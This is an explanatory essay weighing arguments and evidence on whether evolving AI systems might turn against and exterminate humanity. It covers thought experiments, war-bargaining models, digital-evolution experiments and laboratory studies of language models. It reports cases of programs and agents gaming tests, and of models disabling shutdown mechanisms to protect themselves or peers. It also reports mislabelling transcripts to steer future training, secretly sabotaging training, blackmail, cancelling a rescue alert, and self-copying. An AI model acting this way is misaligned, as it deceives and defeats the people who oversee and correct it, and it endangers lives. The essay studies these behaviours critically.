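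One commenter on the summary objects that small errors don't inevitably compound, and another says that a superintelligence that let this happen would have to be incompetent. The summary's author replies that no amount of competence can accomplish an impossible task. That would settle the matter if someone had shown that the task is impossible. Ellen says that the formal reasoning takes a lot of time and patience to follow, and that critics tend to dismiss it after some light reading. That may well be true, but outsiders still have little reason to accept a proof that few people have been able to examine.

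Step 6 depends on step 5 and overstates the power of selection, which often preserves several variants instead of only the most efficient. Step 7 is true inside a chip factory, where the heat and chemicals would kill a person, but people can live nearby because those conditions stay inside the building. They would make Earth uninhabitable only if machines expanded until such conditions covered the whole planet. Step 8 is plausible only once machines can produce their own chips and electricity.

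Machines could also expand elsewhere in the solar system rather than on Earth. Landry and Ellen could answer that the machines that stayed on Earth would keep spreading. But an AI with moderately good control could stop them, so this answer also depends on step 5. The summary includes a challenge to sceptics to explain why selection would leave any part of the living world alone indefinitely. Over millions of years, even rare failures of control would happen many times, but they would add up to extinction only if the AI couldn't repair the damage from one before the next.

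### A verdict against biological life

An AI could also end humanity because it cared about people. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a well-designed, benevolent superintelligence that understands suffering better than people do. (Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence.) The machine concludes that conscious life on Earth contains more suffering than joy, and that people can't see this because evolution gave them a bias towards continuing to exist. It decides that non-existence would be in everyone's interest, since nobody can suffer from not existing. Metzinger meant this as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

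The machine's reasoning is open to question. The machine dismisses the wish to live as a product of evolution, but the dislike of pain is a product of evolution too. It also prefers ending conscious life to improving it, although a superintelligence could presumably do a great deal to reduce disease and depression. Finally, anti-natalism is an objection to births, so an AI that accepted it could prevent new births and let everyone already alive grow old. That would leave no people on Earth in little more than a century, without any killing.

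The philosopher R. N. Smart used a more violent version in 1958 to argue against the theory that morality is only about reducing suffering. Under that theory, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. An AI that learned ethics from human writing would come across his objection as well as the theory.

Some people who don't think life is bad, including Moravec, also welcome the idea of AI replacing humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that he would gladly let it determine the future in humanity's place. Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for siding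 with humans against digital minds.

People can welcome a successor to humanity without wanting anyone killed. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book's online material that they favour building minds that surpass humanity one day, but they compare killing everyone in the way to the behaviour of a supervillain. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review by someone who wants to build superintelligence soon, quotes a similar hope from the book that minds from Earth will eventually fill the stars.

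People who regard AI systems as their rightful heirs could still make extermination easier, because they have less reason to resist when those systems take power or to insist on protecting the humans who remain.

### War as a failure of bargaining

AI systems and people might also fight a war that neither side wanted. War is destructive, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly the division that fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why opposing sides so often fail to reach such agreements.

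Suppose people and AI systems are dividing something worth 100. The AI systems have an 80% chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the AI systems and 20 − 10 = 10 to people. Both sides should prefer any agreement that gives the AI systems between 70 and 90.

People and the AI systems might fail to agree because one side has private information. If people believe that the AI systems have only a 50% chance of winning, they think war is worth 40 to them and refuse to give up more than 60. The AI systems could tell people how strong they are, but people might not believe them, because weaker AI systems would say the same thing.

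The two sides can also fail to agree because they can't trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting. Suppose the AI systems have a 50% chance of winning today but will have a 95% chance in ten years, and that only the final division matters. People can expect 40 from a war now. In ten years, the AI systems would have reason to leave them at most 15, and people couldn't rely on a promise of more because nobody could enforce it. People therefore have a reason to attack now, which gives the AI systems a reason to attack first. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks that both kinds of failure are especially likely in this case, because AI abilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly.

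If AI systems already hold nearly all the power, people have very little to bargain with, but the systems would also give up very little by sparing them. An AI that cares only about energy and wants the Sun's entire output, for example, would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion by leaving people the sunlight that reaches Earth. It should prefer peace if its chance of losing a war, plus the share of the output that the war would use up, is greater than that, so a one-in-two-billion chance of defeat would be enough.

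But people who survive could still threaten the AI later. If there were also a one-in-two-billion chance that they would one day build a rival that defeated it, the AI would do better to fight. Soares's argument about threats is therefore partly about whether people can credibly promise never to build another superintelligence. They can't, unless they let the AI take away their means of building one.

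### Legal rights for AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more valuable to AI systems before a conflict starts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they point out that an AI has no property and can't enforce a contract, and that its owners can switch it off or retrain it at any time. An AI whose goals differ from its owners' therefore loses little by rebelling. Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. They argue for these rights on the grounds of human safety, whether or not the systems are conscious.

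Trade would then give both sides something to lose. Suppose that a rebellion is worth 80 to an AI, trade with people is worth 5 a year, and the AI values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. The trade is worth about 5 / 0.05 = 100 in total, more than the rebellion, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein think that rights not to be mistreated would do less to keep the peace, because such rights don't give the two sides a reason to deal with each other.

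The most serious objection is that these gains could shrink. If AI systems improved until trade with people was worth only 3 a year, the total would fall to about 60, and the AI systems would again gain more by rebelling. Salib and Goldstein answer that, because of comparative advantage, an AI that was better at everything could still save time by leaving some tasks to people. Yudkowsky's reply about horses applies here, because the tasks would have to be worth more to the AI than the land and energy that people use.

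Property rights could also speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems accumulate wealth and spend it on political influence. Once AI systems held most of the power, people would need protection. Property law might protect them if AI systems relied on the same law in dealing with one another and didn't want to weaken it by robbing anyone. But AI systems could instead write a law that covered only themselves.

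### Whether they could do it

An AI that wanted to kill everyone might be unable to. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined several kinds of catastrophe that an AI might try to cause (*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation). They couldn't rule out extinction but concluded that causing it would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave about 800,000 survivors.

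According to the RAND study, an AI would need to aim at human extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people well enough to avoid being stopped, and keep itself running after they were gone. An AI that attacked too early would lose its electricity supply along with the people who maintained it. The researchers think an attempt would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

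AI systems that already governed the world would have less need to deceive people, and people would have fewer ways to respond. To exterminate everyone, the systems would still have to find survivors in even the most remote places, and any they missed would pose little threat to them.

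## What evolving programs have done in computer simulations

For decades, researchers have watched computer programs much simpler than AI systems evolve. In a typical digital evolution experiment, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors, so some offspring differ from their parents. Memory and processor time are limited, so programs that copy themselves faster or take up less space tend to crowd out the rest. After many generations, the experimenter looks at what the surviving programs do.

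*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such experiments producing unexpected results. Engineers usually give each program a score and copy the high scorers, as in a breeder scenario. Other researchers set no score and let the programs compete for memory and processor time, as in an ecosystem scenario.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, which Tom Ray developed in 1990, belongs to the second type. It deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. A complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing, although Ray had expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened.

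Some programs lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instructions instead. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so copying them took less processor time. They found their hosts by matching short patterns of code, and hosts whose patterns no longer matched were immune until new parasites evolved. Hyper-parasites took processor time from the parasites and used it to copy themselves. Other programs cooperated with identical neighbours by sharing code, and cheats evolved that stole processor time from the cooperating programs.

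These programs had no goals and no idea that other programs existed, so exploitation doesn't require intent. But the exploiters in Tierra never united, because hyper-parasites exploited the parasites. Parasites also needed hosts to copy themselves, so a lineage that wiped out its hosts would have died out too. This dependence protects hosts only until the parasites find another way to reproduce, much as Butler expected machines to need people only until they could build more machines themselves.

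### Programs that passed the test

Charles Ofria used Avida, a similar system, to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

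The test environment always supplied the same inputs. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test inputs to match those in the main population. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms then evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

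Müller and colleagues expect this when control over reproduction is imperfect, and it happened even though Ofria could delete any organism. He eventually succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, regardless of what it had done in the test. This gives some support to Rana and Singh's proposal that AI developers keep lineage records, though Ofria had the advantage of seeing every organism.

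Another result bears on whether values would drift. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, evolution turned mutation off. Most mutations do harm, so this helps in the short run, but it prevents a population from adapting later. A lineage can therefore evolve to resist change without having any goals, whereas Omohundro expects AI systems to resist change because they have goals to protect.

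The other result came from Aevol, a system in which organisms could release a molecule that helped all their neighbours. At first, releasing it barely reduced an organism's own reproduction. Once the organisms had evolved to release it, the researchers made that reduction larger. Most populations soon stopped releasing the molecule, but some kept doing so every time the researchers repeated the experiment. In those populations, the genes for helping often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually have damaged the other. Concern for people might similarly survive in an AI lineage, even if it were somewhat disadvantageous, if losing it would also damage abilities that selection favours. Hendrycks's argument that AIs with looser constraints will outcompete others depends on lineages being able to lose constraints without losing those abilities.

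Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising, so they show what evolutionary selection can do but not how often it produces such results.

### Generosity over ten generations

More recent experiments use language models as the organisms. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the cooperation experiment mentioned earlier, in which groups of 12 agents played a game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half the agents could give some of what they had to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so giving could benefit the giver only through reputation. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three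 models.

Average wealth rose reliably across generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, wealth declined slightly in all five runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group inevitably becomes mutually selfish if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

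They also let agents spend some of their own resources to take resources away from a partner. This option helped the Claude agents, which almost never used it. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources.

It is unclear how much of this change came from selection. New agents rewrote the survivors' advice, and Claude may tend to make advice more generous when it rewrites it, even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues raise this problem and used the random-replacement version of their market experiment to try to address it. Vallinder and Hughes also told their agents how the game worked and that the best half would survive, so some of the change may have come from planning.

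*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) and much larger groups. It modelled people who see how well others' agents do and copy the most successful ones. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate in all three games, and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games.

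Small groups help cooperators because the share of cooperators varies more from one small group to another. If half of a population cooperates and groups form at random, on average one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, and these groups will do well enough that others copy them. A group of 100 would almost never consist entirely of cooperators. The study leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching to another agent, both of which would slow the copying.

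This kind of selfishness would make it harder for AIs to unite, but the agents in these games weren't cooperating against anyone. Vallinder and Hughes end by asking how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against human interests, but their game includes no humans for the agents to collude against.

### Attacks under scarcity

Sugarscape is a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models into a similar world, a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent to take its energy.

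In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. An agent could live for about 20 steps by staying still, or perhaps twice as long if it killed the other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

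These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials and that GPT-4o's 83% was five attacks. When the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. I think it is at least as good a sign that GPT-4o was continuing whichever kind of story the prompt suggested. The prompt also listed killing among the available actions, though softer wording gave similar results.

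The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. In another test, agents were told to collect a treasure that lay beyond lethal poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time.

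Although agents in this world reproduce, it is hardly an evolution experiment, because parents and children ran the same model with the same basic instructions, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Any tendency to attack came from the models' training, probably from human writing about survival, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest. AI systems could therefore start out with some of the behaviour that evolution would have to produce in the extermination story.

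### Deception that wins customers

In the Sugarscape world, agents could harm only each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that competed for an audience's approval. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for deception and other harmful content.

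Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training by the second method. The trained model beat the untrained one about 57.5% of the time. One post gave the death toll of a real bombing as 80 instead of 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as "silicone", a material the product description never mentioned. The models did this despite instructions to stick to the facts.

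Other effects were much smaller. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points when it trained only on winning pitches, and its deception rose by 5.7%. The second method produced the 14% rise, which took deceptive pitches from 2.3% to 2.6% of the total, or about three more in every thousand. Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

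When Qwen was trained on winning sales pitches, it became more deceptive but hardly any more successful. El and Zou compared each model with the same model before this training, so some of the change may be due to further training of any kind rather than to the audience's choices. A third version, trained on pitches picked at random, would help to separate the two. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which tested how persuasive the pitches were but not whether they were honest.

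*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift in agents that revised their own strategies as they competed, for example in bidding for work. Across 50 scenarios, the six agents moved towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed, and increasingly found justifications for it. Since nothing copied the winners or removed the losers, the source of this drift was continued learning, one of the five sources, but the result was similar to that of selection.

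### An agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a real AI lineage because its organisms are working software. It began with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix other programs. At each step, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent studied its own failures, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code to include it. The new version then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance of reproducing, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

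The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, and only the code around it changed, such as the tools for editing files and the procedure for checking an answer. After 80 steps over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the first agent solved 19% and the best agent 59.5%.

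The lineage that led to the best agent included two versions that did worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version instead of the whole archive, one bad change made later progress harder. So a successful lineage can include traits that were not useful at every step.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, and the agents ran in closed environments with time limits. But in another run, where the goal was to stop the model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. As in Ofria's experiment, they had evolved a way to pass the test. This happened more often when they could see the code that checked them.

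Agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive, so Boudry is right to call this breeding. The system's successors leave less to the designers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, as well as by the agent's own results. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. An agent that controls how it changes still doesn't control which agents get copied, and it would need to control both to leave the breeder scenario completely.

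### Worlds without people

None of these experiments showed agents uniting against a distinct class of beings they depended on. Most couldn't have, because agents were the only kind of being in their worlds, as in the Donor Game and Sugarscape.

El and Zou's simulated audience comes closest to such a class, because the models could succeed only by pleasing it. The models exploited the audience a little more as they trained. But each model worked alone, had no way to get rid of its audience, and had nothing to gain from doing so.

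An experiment in automatic program repair, described by Lehman and colleagues, comes closest to a joint victory over humans. The experimenters scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which they kept in separate files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all its rivals. The deletion helped every program and thwarted the experimenters, but it involved no communication or loyalty among the programs.

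These experiments are also short. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment ran for ten generations. In that time, the variant with a 1% advantage in the earlier example would have grown only from 1% of the population to about 1.1%, which is too small a share to appear in a population of 12, where one agent is about 8%. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. If agents united in one run out of ten on average, there would be a 59% chance of never seeing it in five runs.

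Longer experiments with more runs would fix this, and researchers could add a second class of beings that supplied the agents with electricity and could switch them off. But the researchers would still have to decide how those beings could respond, whether the agents could find another source of electricity, and how much each side would gain or lose from a fight. In the earlier example of a rebellion, changing how much an AI would lose if it failed was enough to change its decision.

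## What laboratory tests of language models show

Researchers have also tested parts of the extermination story on the language models behind today's chatbots and agents. They put a model in an invented situation, or train it on new text, and record what it does. These tests don't involve evolution.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on value drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave AI agents a simulated investment fund to manage and a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but no instruction to change the goal. Each agent's drift score measured how much its choices differed from those it made without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of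 its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted in the direction they were pressured. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Telling the agents that this was their only goal removed most of the drift. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Some of the drift was therefore a return from a narrow instruction to earlier training.

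In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. They drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's buying never drifted in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept shares it should have sold. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents tend to continue whatever behaviour makes up most of their record. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly reduced the drift, so length alone doesn't explain it. However, most of the correlations that supported their explanation were not statistically significant.

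Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, which hardly drifted under the same pressure. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and could see its record, several followed its example over the written goal, which hadn't changed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. An early version of an AI that drifted could similarly influence more capable successors that inherit its records. However, this test used a single record of drift, and other records might have had less influence.

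Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The agents had instructions to treat insured patients first, but messages from the administration and the deaths of untreated patients pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most people would probably prefer an agent that drifted in this case, so the drift score, which measures departure from instructions, doesn't always indicate harm. The experiments tested only goals that the researchers wrote into prompts, so they don't show whether models have stable aims of their own.

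### Traits that pass between models

One model can also influence another by producing its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only the numbers. After they trained a "student" model on these lists, it named that animal as its favourite more often than before. They also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed.

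If this happened in real AI development, a harmful trait could pass down a lineage through data that looked harmless to inspectors. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. Before training, a version of Qwen named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead of an add-on.

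The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had instructions identifying it as Qwen during both training and testing. With no instructions during testing, it named them only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same was true of OpenAI's models, which had shown the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service.

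These experiments covered only one teacher and one student. If each student in a longer lineage passed on half of the extra preference it had received, less than a thousandth would be left after ten generations. A trait could last much longer if selection also favoured it, or if developers copied the model directly.

### Hostility after narrow training

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. This weakens the argument that random drift is unlikely to produce a goal as specific as wanting every human dead. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.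 The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Models trained on secure code didn't become hostile. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns of activity inside the model that resembled a "misaligned persona" and were also active when it read the words of morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened these patterns and better when they weakened them. Their explanation was that the model had already learned to imitate villains from human writing, and that training on insecure code made it do so more often. A lineage of AIs could likewise learn hostility towards humans from the past century of writing about hostile machines.

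But the hostility was easy to remove. The OpenAI researchers largely restored normal behaviour by training on a few hundred good examples. Even on questions Betley and colleagues selected, the model gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. An agent this inconsistent would be bad at conspiring against humans, though it could still do harm when it was hostile.

### Loyalty to other models

AI systems that united against humans would need to protect one another from them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, tested eight models for this behavior. In its scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained the other model, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The scenarios gave the first model information about their past work together but no instruction to prevent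 the shutdown.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good colleague. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, arguing that its colleague deserved an appeal. Models also protected uncooperative colleagues, though less often. They protected themselves more when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time in that case, compared with 1% otherwise.

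According to Fortune (2026), Song's team suggested several explanations, including imitation of human loyalty, a general aversion to harming others, and "something resembling AI solidarity." Only solidarity would divide AI systems from people. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers repeated part of the experiment with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI. Some of the original rates were unstable. Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers repeated the tests, although the general pattern held.

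Models that protect any colleague, human or AI, would be unreliable inspectors, but they would not naturally be hostile to humanity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested whose opinions models follow and found a loyalty more partial to AI. The model favoured a consensus among AI systems most strongly, but it did not discount a consensus among humans. The study suggests that models probably learned from human writing to favour insiders. It also notes that developers write much more about how models should treat users than about how they should treat other AI systems.

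It is less clear whether models are loyal to models from other companies. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with either mass surveillance or experiments designed to distress AI systems, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse.

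Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their answers, compared with 1% to 14% for judges from four other developers. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3%. The judges had read the same transcripts, so the difference came from what they expected the label to do. Most Claude judges declined to give any label when given that option, but some still gave the wrong one.

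This could be loyalty to Claude or agreement with what Claude had done. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models often treat as morally important, and didn't include similar refusals by other companies' models. If a Claude judge protected GPT's refusal to help with mass surveillance, it would be defending a value rather than another Claude model.

Omohundro predicted that AI systems would try to protect their goals from change, and these judges tried to influence the values of future models. One of those values was opposition to mass surveillance, so goal preservation could sometimes protect people. But the judges also tried to prevent their developers from deciding what the next generation would be like.

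In another scenario, an AI company was about to change a model in a way that might leave it unable to withdraw its consent to training. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models often intervened openly but never secretly sabotaged the work in a total of 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues worry that one AI could sabotage a training run and another could cover it up because it shared the objection. No model in these tests both secretly sabotaged training and mislabelled transcripts at a high rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong label only about 1% of the time, and the Claude models that mislabelled transcripts did not secretly sabotage training. Twenty runs per model could also miss rare sabotage.

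### A choice to let someone die

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would let a person die. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a scenario in which an executive who planned to replace the AI became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The AI could cancel the alert that would have brought help. On average, the models canceled it about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

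In related scenarios, models blackmailed the executive or leaked company secrets. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the company's goals and the AI's, the only such behavior was one leak in 100 runs by Llama 4 Maverick. The blackmail and leaks were therefore responses to the situation rather than habits.

The situation left the models few alternatives. In some versions, emails showed that other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried persuasion before blackmail. Anthropic called the server-room scenario extremely contrived. The results are relevant to an AI that feels threatened, but the machines in the extermination story already hold most of the power. The scenario also had only one victim, who was about to replace the AI. Cancelling his alert doesn't show that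 a model would kill people who posed no threat to it, let alone all of them.

### Are the models acting out a story?

A language model learns to continue text, and human writing contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off. A prompt in which an executive plans to replace an AI, and the AI then finds compromising emails, reads like the opening of such a story, so the model might just be continuing the story. Boudry makes a similar point about deception, comparing it to a chatbot that declares undying love and appears to have romantic feelings without having them.

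The usual reply is that a model can cause harm even if it is only playing a role. If a model in charge of real emergency alerts cancelled one because its emails resembled a thriller, the person in the server room would still die. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough, and Song told Kahn that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism.

But the explanation affects how we should expect models to behave outside the tests. A model that harms people only when its instructions resemble a thriller should be safer in an ordinary office, while one with a lasting aim would look for opportunities there too. In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers removed language from prompts that stressed how important it was for the AI to achieve its goal, and the risk of scheming to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing. They found that businesses almost never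 use such language. Song said that her team's prompts didn't contain it either, so it can't explain why models protected one another in her experiments.

Anthropic also compared runs where Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real with runs where it stated that it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but only about 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. If it were knowingly playing a part, it should have misbehaved more when it recognised the fiction.

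That makes deliberate play-acting a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out imitation. A model may continue a villain's story while the setting seems real, then switch to playing a well-behaved assistant when it detects a test. Anthropic also didn't randomize which runs would seem real, so the scenarios that Claude believed may have differed in other ways from those it doubted.

A more direct experiment changed the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test seems to explain some of its good behaviour, but not all of it, because the model still didn't use blackmail in about 93% of cases. In the sabotage scenario, suspecting a test made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in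 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

A model that acts out hostile roles may still be dangerous, but the extermination scenario requires hostility that persists when the model's role changes. The same model might play a rebel in one conversation and a loyal guard in the next. Copies of it could act together if they all received similar prompts at once, but a plan that took decades would require a role or an aim that lasted as long. None of these experiments followed a model for anywhere near that long.

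### Self-copying

AI lineages would need a way to reproduce in order to evolve outside human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models complete individual tasks that self-copying would require. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but a system would have to complete all the tasks to copy itself. If copying required four independent steps, a model with a 60% chance of completing each would succeed about 13% of the time, and a model with a 5% chance would succeed about six times in a million. Moderate improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing the whole process, especially if a system can try again after failing.

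In 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make complete copies of themselves without human help. According to Müller and colleagues, some did so without explicit prompting. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These were laboratory results, and making one copy is easier than keeping it running while people try to remove it.

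Müller and colleagues accept that self-copying in these tests is not yet a result of evolution. For selection to act on the copies, they would also have to differ from one another and spread at least as fast as people shut them down. If each copy made an average of 0.9 lasting copies before someone shut it down, a population of 1,000 would fall to about five after 50 generations. At 1.1 copies each, it would grow to more than 100,000. The tests measured whether models could copy themselves, but not whether the copies would spread faster than people could shut them down on real networks.

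## What AI agents and self-copying software have done on real networks

Software much simpler than a language model has copied itself across real networks since the early 1970s. The best-known early example is the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. This one reached an estimated 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and slowed many of them to a halt because it kept reinfecting them.

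Later worms spread much faster. In January 2003, the number of computers running the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000, roughly Slammer's eventual total, in less than two and a half minutes. But it soon ran out of vulnerable machines, and administrators blocked its traffic and installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier. After the first few minutes, each copy made, on average, far fewer than one lasting copy.

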